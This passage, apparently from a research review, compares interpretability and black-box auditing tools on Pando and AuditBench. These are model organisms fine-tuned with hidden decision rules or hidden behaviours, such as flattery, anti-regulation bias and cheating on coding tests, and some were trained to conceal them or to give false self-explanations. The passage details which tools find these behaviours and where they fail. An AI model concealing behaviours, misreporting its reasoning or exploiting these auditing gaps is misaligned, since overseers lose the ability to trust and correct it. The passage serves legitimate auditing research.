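| 2006 | Front-wheel | 7 | 29 | Yes |

Any limit on miles per gallon between 30 and 35 fits all ten cars. So does a different rule: buy a car from 2009 or earlier if it has front-wheel drive, and buy a newer car if it has at least seven seats. On cars outside these ten, the second rule would be right only about half the time. From the examples alone, the only reason to reject it is that it is more complicated, but many of Pando's true rules are just as complicated.

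Relevance patching gives another reason. Averaged over the ten cars, it gave miles per gallon a score of 20.7, horsepower 9.8, and year, drive and seats 7.0 or less. GPT-5.1 concluded that the model buys cars with at most 32 miles per gallon, and this rule predicted 97% of the other decisions. The few errors probably came from cars with 33 or 34. In this run, GPT-5.1 was also given the model's own explanations and a list of one-field rules to consider. The average was more reliable than the scores for individual cars. For the car with 30 miles per gallon, price scored 6.5 and miles per gallon only 2.5.

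The same agent did worse on a model whose rule combined colour, horsepower and drive. Those three fields had the highest average scores, but GPT-5.1 left out horsepower and concluded that the model buys white cars with front-wheel drive. This inferred rule predicted 75% of the model's decisions.

### The elicitation confounder

If a model explains itself truthfully, an auditor can learn its rule by asking. A study that tests a white-box tool without also trying this may credit the tool with a discovery that needed no access to the model's internals. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder. They prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can add:

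0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- D is the set of labelled examples, and V is the model's explanation.
- W is the output of the white-box tool.
- X is a new input, and Y is the model's decision on it.
- Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that sees X and whatever is in the brackets.
- I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for somebody who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input.

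The gain can't be negative, because the best predictor can ignore the tool. The gain also has an upper limit. The best predictor always chooses the likelier answer, so its accuracy is 50% plus the average distance between the probability of a "yes" and 50%. The tool can raise accuracy only by changing that probability, so the gain is at most the average size of the change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits the size of the change in terms of the information gained.

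If the tool provides 0.02 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), it can add at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the explanation already determines every decision, the tool provides no information and no gain. The bound is not useful for very informative tools. A yes-or-no decision carries at most 0.69 nats, for which the formula allows a gain of 59 points, but no tool can improve on guessing by more than 50 points.

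The proposition is about the best possible predictor, which GPT-5.1 isn't. A real agent can do worse with a tool than without it, because the tool's output distracts the agent. It can also do better with a tool that adds no new information, if the output draws its attention to a pattern it had missed in the examples.

Tools that describe activations in words have a related problem. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested one that works much like an activation oracle on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, the tool answered 64% correctly, and the same language model scored 64% when given only the input text. With Ministral, the tool scored 61% and the model given only the text scored 68%. Good results on such questions therefore don't show that a tool has read anything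 from the activations that wasn't already in the prompt.

### Which tools helped

The table shows the percentage of decisions the agent predicted correctly, averaged over all four depths. Each figure covers about 240 models and has a 90% margin of error of roughly two percentage points.

| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
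| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder units | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, with a tree-voting program | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Reading the explanations works better than any other tool when they are true, but makes the agent slightly worse than it would be with the examples alone when they are false. Relevance patching helps in all three groups, and plain gradients help less. The other white-box tools stay within about a point of the baseline or fall below it. Zhong and colleagues report in an online recap that they tried at least five ways of presenting sparse autoencoder units and worked hard on the format of the circuit tracing output, without success.

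The 81.8% may underestimate what asking the model can achieve, because ten tokens are too few for an explanation that names three or four fields with their values, and each explanation covers only the branch that one input followed.

In the last row of the table, a simple program replaces GPT-5.1, and its results weaken the case for relevance patching. The program generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples, and has the rest vote on each new input. It uses the fact that the rule is a tree, which GPT-5.1 isn't told, but it has no access to the model's internals. Among models with false explanations, it comes within 0.2 points of relevance patching. Among models with no explanation, it makes up 2.1 of the 4.7 points by which relevance patching leads. Part of that lead therefore arises because GPT-5.1 doesn't get everything it could from the examples.

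Zhong and colleagues also had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours trying to improve on these results. It tried 78 variants, the best of which combined relevance patching with the model's own explanation and a list of candidate rules. On car-buying models without trained explanations, this combination reached 82.7%, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching alone. The agent found no new source of information about the rule.

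### More complex rules and fewer examples

The advantage of relevance patching depends on the tree's depth. The next table covers models with no explanation. The field score is an F1 score that measures how well the fields in the agent's rule match the fields that matter.

| Depth | Accuracy, examples only | Accuracy, relevance patching | Field score, examples only | Field score, relevance patching |
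|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 | 96.6 | 92.5 | 98.6 |
| 2 | 83.9 | 90.4 | 75.5 | 90.2 |
| 3 | 64.5 | 70.9 | 44.5 | 67.9 |
| 4 | 57.2 | 60.8 | 34.0 | 56.7 |

At depth 1, the examples are nearly enough on their own and leave little room for improvement. At depth 4, relevance patching raises the field score by 22.7 points but accuracy by only 3.6.

The two measures diverge because knowing which fields matter isn't enough to determine the rule. A tree of depth 4 has 16 end points, each with its own answer. If each receives an equal share of the inputs, ten random examples will reach between seven and eight of them on average. An auditor who knew all four fields and every threshold would still know the answer for only 48% of new inputs and would have to guess the rest, for an accuracy of about 74%. The same calculation gives an accuracy of 97% at depth 2.

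The agent's 60.8% at depth 4 is well below even 74% and barely better than the 59.0% from copying the model's decision on the most similar example. When the agent names a field at this depth, it is right 81% of the time, but it finds only 46% of the fields that matter.

With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching leads by about 10 points in the groups with no explanation or a false one. The lead shrinks as examples are added, because more examples rule out more of the wrong rules. The ranking of the tools stays the same from three examples to 50.

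However, the examples are random, and the agent can't choose its own. A real auditor could learn much of what the gradients show by testing the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues describe. Zhong and colleagues did this to establish which fields matter in each model, making 10,000 changes to each field.

### Why gradients help

Only the gradient methods help, even though all of the white-box tools read the same model. Zhong and colleagues looked for the reason in 80 car-buying models. For each tool, they scored every two-valued field on every example. For relevance patching and gradients, the score was the total over the field's tokens. For the logit lens, it was the logit of the field's name, and for sparse autoencoders, it depended on the active units whose descriptions mention the field.

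They then asked how much of the variation in these scores comes from which field is being scored, how much more from the field's value, and how much more from whether the model's rule uses the field. Only the last part helps find the rule.

| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
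| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Autoencoder units, ranked by how distinctive they are | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder units, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

On average, relevance patching gives the car's condition (new or used) a score of 9.0 when the rule uses it and 2.5 when it doesn't. Among the distinctive autoencoder units, condition comes up an average of 123 times when the rule uses it and 110 times when it doesn't, and colour never comes up in either case. Those units show that the model's input is about a car, which is true of every model in the set.

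Gradients stay small for a field that the model reads and then ignores, because changing it barely affects the decision. Relevance patching probably does better because its backward pass is less noisy. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat several parts of the network, such as the attention weights and the scaling in normalisation layers, as constants during that pass.

These figures depend on how the researchers turned each tool's output into a score. The logit of a field's name is only one part of the logit lens's output, so the 2.3% doesn't prove that the output contains no trace of the rule. But GPT-5.1 was given the lens's top tokens at every layer, and it didn't find the rule there either.

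### Depth is a poor measure of complexity

Because the answers at the ends of each tree are random, some tests make no difference. If a tree tests the price but both branches lead to "buy", the price is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues examined 20 Pando trees at each depth and found that ten at depth 2 and two at depth 3 reduce to a single field. One depth-3 tree reduces to "buy if used", and every method they tried recovered it perfectly. The methods averaged 63% on another depth-3 tree that depends on three fields.

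Wang and colleagues measure complexity by how well the best rule that uses only one field predicts the model's decisions on 100 inputs. Among trees of the same depth, this measure's rank correlation with accuracy was between 0.46 and 0.78 for each of the nine methods they ran.

Rule complexity also explained why models that had kept more of their general knowledge seemed easier to audit, even for the agent that saw only ten examples. That agent never uses the model's general knowledge, so the knowledge can't have helped it. Simple rules are easier to find, and fine-tuning on them damages the model less. Once Wang and colleagues controlled for complexity, the relationship disappeared.

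An auditor would struggle to use this measure with only ten examples. For the model that depends on colour, horsepower and drive, a rule based on the car's year fits eight of the ten examples, although the year is irrelevant. The measure is more dependable with 100 examples, but an auditor who has that many needs the tools less.

Complex rules also produce noisier scores. Wang and colleagues ran the relevance patching agent five times on one model of depth 3 and got accuracies of 76%, 87%, 47%, 57% and 77%. The agent scored 100% every time on a model of depth 1. A difference of a few points between tools therefore shows up only in averages over many models.

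### Pando as a map

A map of Pando's results would have three axes: the faithfulness of the explanation, the complexity of the rule and the number of examples. Only faithfulness clearly changes which tool is best. Complexity and the number of examples mostly change how much the choice of tool matters. It matters most when the rule is moderately complex and when there are few examples.

Even the first axis helps a selector little. Relevance patching averages 79.3% over the three groups, and switching to the model's explanation whenever it is true would raise this to 80.1%. Relying on an explanation that may be false does better than relevance patching on average only if the probability that it is true is above 70%, because a false explanation does 5.6 points worse than relevance patching and a true one only 2.4 points better.

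That probability has to come from somewhere. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, describe a test that needs no planted rule. A second language model sees one of the target model's answers and predicts its answer to a similar question, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

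(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, explanations produced between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. The same formula applied to Pando's averages gives 33% for true explanations, 6% for models with no trained explanation and −8% for false explanations. The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but the 18 ordinary models' explanations seem to contain real information.

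The explanations were also sometimes badly wrong. Between 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, misled all five of the predicting models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. A good average score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's explanations are reliable for the particular behaviour an auditor is worried about, especially if the model has learned to hide it.

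Pando covers a narrow range of cases. All the models are fine-tuned copies of one small model, and the rules are synthetic. Each field is a labelled piece of text, so adding up gradients over its tokens is easy. An auditor who wants to know when a model flatters its users has no such list of fields, and the cause may be something like the user's apparent confidence, which is spread over the whole conversation. Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning did some harm, as models trained only to decide kept about 86% of the original's chat quality. When they retrained 80 of these models more gently, the logit lens improved most on those that regained the most general ability, so the damage may have contributed to the logit lens's poor results.

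Zhong and colleagues trust their negative results more than their positive ones because they think a tool that fails in such a simple setting is unlikely to be ready for real audits. But a real audit may also look for a hidden topic rather than a decision rule. The logit lens fails to find a threshold on miles per gallon, yet it easily revealed some of the models that had learned to bring up submarines, because the answer was a word it could display. A tool's failure on Pando is therefore good evidence that it will miss hidden decision rules, but much weaker evidence that it will miss hidden topics.

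## Auditing tools on 56 models: a worked map

Pando's models hide decision rules, but auditors usually look for less precisely defined behaviours, such as a habit of flattering users or a secret loyalty to one country. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviours of this sort and had an investigator agent look for them with 13 sets of tools. They graded the agent's final answer the same way for every set, so the scores share a scale, unlike the percentages, ratings and probabilities in *The Model Organism Lottery*. We can therefore estimate how much a selector would gain.

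### Fourteen behaviours and four kinds of training

All the models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in almost every answer. Others appear only in particular contexts. The Anti-AI Regulation models argue against regulating AI when a conversation turns to specific laws. The Contextual Optimism models give only positive feedback to users from Anthropic but behave normally with everyone else.

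The researchers used two methods to train each behaviour into the models, demonstrations and documents. The demonstrations were 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The documents were 40,000 invented reports of evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. Training on the documents works because Llama learns how PRISM-4 behaves, then behaves the same way when its prompt calls it PRISM-4.

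When questioned, the models trained on documents admitted to the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on demonstrations did so on about 9%. The researchers therefore added one of two kinds of concealment training. The milder kind teaches a model to imitate answers that reveal nothing, and the stronger kind also penalises answers that confess. In the first round of experiments, which Sheshadri and colleagues published in March 2026, the stronger kind reduced confessions to 2% or less. The two training methods and two kinds of concealment training give four configurations, with 14 models in each.

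After all this training, every model still showed its behaviour more strongly than ordinary Llama. But the researchers used a fixed amount of training data for each method, whereas Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the amount until the behaviours were equally strong. Some differences between configurations may therefore reflect how often the behaviour appears.

### The investigator and its tools

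The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It can always chat with the target model, including in long conversations, and set the target's system prompt. In 12 of the 13 configurations it also has one extra tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it lists ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model checks whether any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times for each combination of target model and tools, for a total of 11,648 audits.

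Four of the extra tools are black-box:

- prefilling, in which the agent writes the first words of the target's answer;
- user sampling, in which the target writes a message as if it were the user;
- text completion, in which the target continues a plain text outside the chat format;
- Petri, a separate automated auditor that runs test conversations based on 106 standard scenarios and passes on the 50 most suspicious.

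Three more tools are "scaffolded" versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion. In these, another language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs the target on all of them and returns the results together. The remaining five tools are white-box: sparse autoencoder units, the logit lens, activation oracles, steering towards honesty and steering towards confession.

Because the agent can always chat with the model, a tool can lower the agent's success only by using up its effort or misleading it. Wrong guesses don't lower the score as long as one of the ten is right. Since every model has a hidden behaviour, the benchmark does not show how often a tool would lead an agent to report one in a model that has none.

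### Results by training configuration

The agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of audits with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best black-box tool. The scaffolded versions of user sampling and text completion were the two strongest tools in the first round of experiments.

White-box tools helped on only one configuration, the models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, where they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They lowered it on others. On the hardest configuration, the models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger concealment training, no tool of any kind raised success by more than 2.1 points over chat alone.

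These figures also imply that the best black-box tool beat chat by at least 29.3 points on average across the three easier configurations. Its average lead across all four is 22.5 points, or 90 in total, and at most 2.1 of those points can come from the hardest configuration. That leaves at least 87.9 for the other three. The 29.3-point average is more than four times what white-box tools added on the one configuration that suited them.

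Scaffolded user sampling and text completion were especially effective on models trained on documents. One likely reason is that these models learned about their behaviour from descriptions of it, and can produce similar descriptions outside the assistant role. Models trained on demonstrations were harder to audit across behaviours and types of tool. This pattern is more consistent than the one in *The Model Organism Lottery*, where the easiest training method to detect varied by quirk. But those models were much smaller and had no concealment training, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

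Sheshadri and colleagues later found a fault in the data for the stronger concealment training. About 11% of the training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been, so some models finished an answer and then wrote the user's reply as well. The worst-affected model did this in 66% of its responses in a test. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The average for chat alone barely changed, from about 37% to 35.5%.

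### Behaviours that some tools find and others miss

The averages hide very large differences on some behaviours. In the first round of experiments, the agent with chat alone never identified Anti-AI Regulation in the model trained on documents with milder concealment. It succeeded in 3 of 16 runs with sparse autoencoders, 5 with steering towards confession and 14 with activation oracles. The sparse autoencoder listed units for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until it noticed the bias. In the later experiments, sparse autoencoders raised detection of one behaviour from 1 run in 16 to 8.

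Contextual Optimism was the opposite case. Chat rarely revealed it and none of the white-box tools helped. With scaffolded user sampling, however, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and in all 16 on the model trained on demonstrations. When the target had to write messages as a user, it generated users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target responded to users from different AI companies. The success on the model trained on demonstrations is slightly surprising, because its training scored only the assistant's side of each conversation.

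The white-box tools may have failed on Contextual Optimism because of the text they were applied to. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle tools all used activations from the same 50 general prompts, and the agent could not choose others. If none of the prompts mentioned Anthropic, the activations may have contained little sign of the behaviour. The tools might do better if the agent could choose the text, at least once it had some idea of what to look for.

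Petri succeeded about as often as chat overall, but it found more behaviours that develop over several turns, such as growing steadily more enthusiastic or giving in to the user. A selector could therefore do better than either tool alone by choosing between them.

But a white-box tool that beats chat may not be worth selecting. Scaffolded user sampling, a black-box tool, also found Anti-AI Regulation in all 16 runs, while activation oracles found it in 14. Scaffolded user sampling did best in both examples, so a perfect selector would have gained nothing from access to white-box tools.

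### The tool-to-agent gap

Full audits are expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an investigator. They collected a fixed batch of the tool's outputs on every target and evaluated it with two models. Haiku 4.5 read the whole batch at once and made ten guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model that was given the true behaviour, judged whether each output was strong evidence for it. The researchers counted the targets for which at least 10% of a tool's outputs met that standard.

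Some tools produced relevant evidence in these tests but did not improve the agent's audits. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and propose three causes.

One problem is that agents don't use good tools enough. With user sampling, they typically made five to ten attempts and then went back to ordinary questions, even when their instructions said to use the tool often. With prefilling, they tended to start the target's answer with words it would probably have chosen anyway. Scaffolding generates many varied inputs automatically, so it avoids both too few attempts and predictable prefills, which probably explains much of its success.

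Noisy tools can also distract agents from approaches that would have worked. Agents with Petri's transcripts relied on them too heavily and missed behaviours that chat alone would have revealed. Steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the agents spent their time investigating the false confessions.

The third cause is that recognising evidence is easier than working out what it is evidence for. On a model trained to show one of the 14 behaviours, writing code that passes specific tests without solving the problem, the sparse autoencoder listed a unit for the input and output formats of programming competitions. A judge who already knows the behaviour can see the connection, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked whether the model was cheating on tests.

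Part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured it. For sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, the tests without an agent used activations from a single prompt that asked the target about its goal. The agent received results from 50 prompts, so it had more to read, and perhaps a smaller share of it was relevant.

The size of the gap may also depend on the models. Wang and colleagues studied models with medical biases, measuring both the relevant information in each tool's output and the success of an agent that used the tool. The model properties that predicted one measure were similarly related to the other. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models that put their bias into words more often (correlation 0.79). For the models in this study, how often a model does so may predict success better than anything about its activations.

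All three proposed causes are partly weaknesses of the agent, so a better agent might close the gap. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that it could narrow as agents improve. Much stronger models than Haiku 4.5 are now available, but nobody appears to have repeated the 13 comparisons with one. Evidence from other agents is discouraging for white-box tools so far, since Barez and colleagues cite separate work in which activation oracles gave interpretability agents no clear gains. A stronger agent would also ask better questions in ordinary chat, so it could find more behaviours without making white-box tools more worthwhile.

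### How much of the best score is luck

Noise inflates the highest of several scores. Suppose all 13 configurations have a true success rate of 50% on some model. With 16 runs each, their measured rates have a standard error of 12.5 points, and the best of the 13 will score about 71% on average.

The average score of the best tool per model is therefore difficult to estimate. If 20 of the 56 models were like the one just described and every tool always succeeded or always failed on the rest, choosing a tool for each model would not improve the score, but taking the highest score for each model would show an apparent gain of about 7 points over the true average. It would be fairer to choose a tool for each model using eight of the runs and score that choice on the other eight. This estimate would be slightly low, because the wrong tool will sometimes score highest in the first eight runs.

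Averages over many models are more dependable. For a configuration with 14 models and 16 runs on each, the standard error of a tool's average is

√(v / 224),

where v is the average of p(1 − p) over the models and p is the tool's true success rate on a model. The largest possible v is 0.25, when every model is a coin toss, which gives a standard error of 3.3 points. If the tool succeeds on each model either about 5% or about 95% of the time, v is 0.05 and the standard error is 1.5 points.

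If none of the 12 extra tools made any difference on the hardest configuration, the best-scoring one would still appear to beat chat by about 1.6 standard errors on average, or 2.4 points even with the lower value of v. The largest improvement in the real data was 2.1 points, slightly less than expected by chance, so there is no good evidence that any tool helped there. This small shortfall also fits the researchers' observation that extra tools often made the agent worse on these models.

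Luck explains very little of the best black-box tool's overall lead. Its average comes from 896 runs, so being the highest of 13 could have added at most about 2.8 points to its 58.0%. The lead over chat would still be about 20 points. (This calculation covers only the luck of repeated runs. A different set of 14 behaviours could change the scores by more.)

The white-box gain of 6.7 points on one configuration is less certain, because the average for chat has a standard error of up to 3.3 points. A single behaviour can also produce a gain of about this size. Activation oracles raised the detection of Anti-AI Regulation from 0 to 14 of 16 runs, which alone added 6.25 points to their average over the 14 models.

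The tuning of the tools may also have contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues set the steering strength and the filters for the white-box outputs using 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder concealment training. Six of these, including the Anti-AI Regulation model, belong to the configuration where white-box tools helped. But the other six had learned from demonstrations, and white-box tools brought no similar gain there, so tuning can't be the whole explanation.

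Results on single models need even more caution, because 12 tools on 56 models give 672 comparisons. With sparse autoencoders, successes on one model rose from 1 to 8. If the tool made no difference and the nine successes fell at random among the 32 runs, the chance of one or none falling in the 16 runs with chat alone would be only 0.8%. But if all 672 comparisons resembled this one, about five would show a rise that large by luck. The rise from 0 to 14 is far too big to explain by luck.

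### Footprints of the tools

The natural axes for a map of these results are how the behaviour was trained in and how strongly the model was trained to conceal it. These two features put the 56 models at only four points, with 14 at each. Behaviours at the same point still differ greatly, so the map needs a third feature for whether the behaviour shows in ordinary answers, builds up over a conversation or depends on a trigger.

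| Tool | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | Behaviours that show in ordinary answers, such as flattery and self-promotion | Behaviours that need a particular context |
| Petri | Behaviours that build up over several turns | Behaviours outside its standard scenarios, most of which concern sabotage |
| Scaffolded user sampling and text completion | Models trained on documents; to a lesser extent, demonstrations with milder concealment | Demonstrations with stronger concealment |
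| Activation oracles | Documents with milder concealment, especially Anti-AI Regulation | Contextual Optimism; most other configurations |
| Steering | Some behaviours, when steering towards confession | Models that confess to faults they don't have, when steering towards honesty |
| Sparse autoencoders and logit lens | A few behaviours with a recognisable topic | Most behaviours |

Scaffolded user sampling and text completion have by far the largest footprints. The activation oracles' footprint lies inside the same region, so it would disappear from a map that showed only the best tool at each point.

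The footprint's purity is also low. In the first round of experiments, activation oracles in their best configuration beat chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours, which gives a purity of 57% if "good" means better than chat. If ties were impossible, a tool no better than chat would win on at least 8 of 14 behaviours about 40% of the time. The evidence that oracles help there comes mostly from a few large gains rather than the number of behaviours they helped with.

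### The gain from choosing by configuration

Consider first an auditor who can use only chat and white-box tools. Using white-box tools on documents with milder concealment and chat everywhere else would raise average success from 35.5% to

35.5 + 6.7/4 = 37.2%.

Selection adds only 1.7 points because white-box tools help on just a quarter of the models.

An auditor with all the tools should start from the single best one, at 58.0%. If it also leads on the three easier configurations, a selector can improve on it only on the hardest. Suppose it scores x points below chat there. Since no tool beats chat by more than 2.1 points, choosing the best tool for that configuration would add at most

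(x + 2.1)/4

points to the average over all 56 models. This is 0.5 points if the tool does as well as chat, and 3.0 if it does 10 points worse. After allowing for luck, the 2.1 is best treated as zero, which reduces these gains to 0 and 2.5.

The assumption that one tool leads on all three easier configurations could be wrong, because scaffolded user sampling and text completion perform similarly. If the other tool were 4 points better on one configuration, switching to it there would add another point to the average. Choosing a tool for each configuration would still probably gain a few points at most, while replacing chat with the best black-box tool gains 22.5.

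A selector that chose a tool for each behaviour might gain more, as the differences between Petri and chat suggest. But the auditor doesn't know the behaviour, because the audit is meant to find it. An outside auditor may not know the training configuration either. So the features that could help most are the hardest to get in advance.

### Newer tools

*Introspection Adapters* (April 2026) reports that the same standard investigator did better on the 56 models with an introspection adapter than with any of the earlier tools. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers train to make a model describe what it has learned, and then add to the model they want to audit. The adapter was not trained on models like these. It is a white-box tool because it changes the target's weights, so the advantage of black-box tools in the original comparison was specific to the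 tools tested there.

The adapter made 50 of the 56 models state their hidden behaviour at least once. This is broad coverage, but a model counts towards the 50 even if it did so only once in many attempts.

Introspection adapters were less reliable on the seven other implanted behaviours that Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. They detected some but missed others entirely, consistently reporting a wrong behaviour instead. An agent relying on these reports could be misled, much like one that believes a steered model's false confessions.

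Kutsyk and Zieliński's own adapter detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false reports. It needs the data used to fine-tune the suspect model, which a developer will have but an outside auditor may not. A map that included both kinds of adapter would therefore need a feature recording whether the auditor has access to that data.

All these comparisons use behaviours that researchers deliberately implanted in the models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also measures a tool by how much better an agent does with it than without it, but warns that gains on implanted behaviours may not carry over to ones that arise naturally. If user sampling and text completion succeed in large part because of the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves, their advantage over other tools could be much smaller on a naturally misaligned model.

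## Choosing tools for a new model

An auditor with a new model has no scores yet for how well each tool works on it. The auditor can try several tools and keep whichever does best, or use earlier cases to predict which tool will work. Existing software that recommends explanation methods relies on trials.

### Programs that recommend an explanation method

Many people choose explanation methods for weak reasons. In a small survey of users in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), 46.5% had picked a method because it was popular, 20.9% did not know which method to choose, and 41.9% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 43.

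Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, blame the software's interfaces. Their "selection problem" is different from Rice's, because it concerns the match between a user's question and the kind of answer a method gives. They argue that:

- different methods answer different questions, so only some can resolve a given uncertainty;
- users express their uncertainty in ordinary language, but the software makes them choose a method;
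- nobody can assume that users know how to translate one into the other.

They conclude that users' choices are unreliable. The premises don't fully support this, because a skill may be common even if nobody can assume that users have it. Vlases and Morrison call for studies to check.

They propose having a language model translate the question. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Flash matches each question about medical images to one of four explanation tools. They have not tested whether it chooses better than users do. Even a perfect translation would leave much of the problem unsolved, because LIME and SHAP are both used to identify which inputs mattered and can still give different results.

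AutoXAI, which Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Why Should I Choose You?*, compares the methods that answer the same question. The user supplies a dataset and a model, picks a question and a form of explanation from lists, and weights each desired property, such as faithfulness or brevity. AutoXAI discards the methods that don't fit the request and tries the rest on the user's data, adjusting their settings. Cugny and colleagues prefer this to relying on published benchmarks, whose datasets and models may be unlike the user's.

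In one example, the user gives stability a weight of 1, faithfulness 2 and brevity 0.5. AutoXAI puts the metrics on a common scale and averages the weighted results. For LIME explanations that show one input, the total on a diabetes dataset is

(1 × 0.727 + 2 × 0.833 + 0.5 × 1.351) / 3 = 1.023.

The table gives the totals for explanations of three lengths on two datasets about diabetes.

| Inputs shown | LIME, first dataset | SHAP, first dataset | LIME, second dataset | SHAP, second dataset |
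|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.023 | −0.287 | 1.412 | 1.282 |
| 3 | 1.019 | −0.633 | 0.361 | 0.176 |
| 5 | 0.963 | −0.639 | −0.185 | 0.070 |

LIME is far ahead of SHAP on the first dataset. On the second, the two methods are close, and SHAP leads when the explanation shows five inputs. To predict this difference from past cases, a selector would need a feature that distinguishes the two datasets, whereas AutoXAI only has to run both methods. The ranking also depends on the user's weights. If brevity had a weight of zero, LIME with five inputs would move from third place to first on the first dataset.

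Trials like these can be quick. Measuring the stability of LIME's explanations originally took 488 seconds. Cugny and colleagues cut this to about 1.2 seconds by stopping once the score had settled and reusing earlier calculations, with little change in the result.

PnPXAI, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), works in a similar way but covers more kinds of model. It detects the model's architecture and looks up in a table which methods can run on that architecture and type of data. The table lists nine methods for a convolutional network that answers questions about pictures. To assess how well each method performs, PnPXAI tries different settings on the user's data and keeps those that score best on a chosen metric, which by default measures faithfulness.

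On scans of livers with tumours, this tuning made most methods' explanations concentrate more on the liver, and LIME and Kernel SHAP improved the most. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 31 developers and researchers, who gave the recommendation feature an average satisfaction score of 4.13, apparently out of 5. The survey did not test whether the recommendations were right.

Both programs depend on metrics, and LATEC showed that different metrics can rank the same methods in very different orders. If a metric favours methods that resemble it, recommendations based on that metric will favour them too.

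For mechanistic methods, researchers mostly rely on expert advice. Barez and colleagues organize their guidance by purpose, and separately discuss when probing is appropriate, when to rely on a model's reports about itself, and which methods suit which safety applications. They also list when mechanistic understanding is necessary at all as one of the field's open problems. Such guidance can narrow the options, but it doesn't give the probability that a tool will succeed on a particular model.

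AutoXAI can compare LIME and SHAP by running both on the new model and scoring their output. No metric can score a report about a hidden goal in this way, so an auditor looking for a hidden goal has to choose tools based on how they did on other models.

### Predictions from past cases

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest large study of prediction from past cases. It compared 16 methods for building models that people can read directly, such as small decision trees and short formulas, on 216 real datasets. It then tried to predict the models' accuracy from features of each dataset. There were no separate explanations to evaluate, because a small decision tree, for example, is its own explanation.

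For datasets with a numerical target, such as a price, the features predicted the methods' average performance fairly well, with an R² of 0.64. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, and zero means they are no better than always guessing the average.) The most useful features were the error of a simple nearest-neighbour prediction, the strongest correlation between any one input and the target, and how far the data departed from a straight-line relationship. For datasets with two classes, R² was only 0.28.

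Predicting which datasets are hard is not enough to choose a method, so Billa and colleagues also predicted the difference in performance between each pair of methods. For numerical targets, R² was positive for all but a few pairs of very similar methods, but for class labels it was rarely positive. Predictions for numerical targets became less accurate when the training and test data had different distributions.

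The features therefore worked best for numerical targets, where a selector may be least useful. The explainable boosting machine ranked first overall on these targets, so a user could choose it every time. When the targets were classes, the methods' scores overlapped much more and the best method varied, but the features couldn't predict which method would be best.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an instance space analysis of interpretability methods. Some studies combine the two subjects in the opposite direction:

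- Rodrigues, Barros and colleagues, in *Analyzing datasets under Instance Space Analysis framework*, extend PyHard and use LIME to explain why a data point lies where it does on the map.
- *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) trains probes on a language model's activations to choose an optimisation algorithm, and compares them with classifiers that use features from earlier instance space studies.

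In both, interpretability methods help with algorithm selection. Neither predicts where an interpretability method will succeed.

### The argument for using a map

The case for choosing audit tools with a map rests on four premises:

- The best tool differs from model to model.
- Measurable features predict which tool will be best.
- An auditor can know those features before choosing a tool.
- The pattern in past cases holds for the new model.

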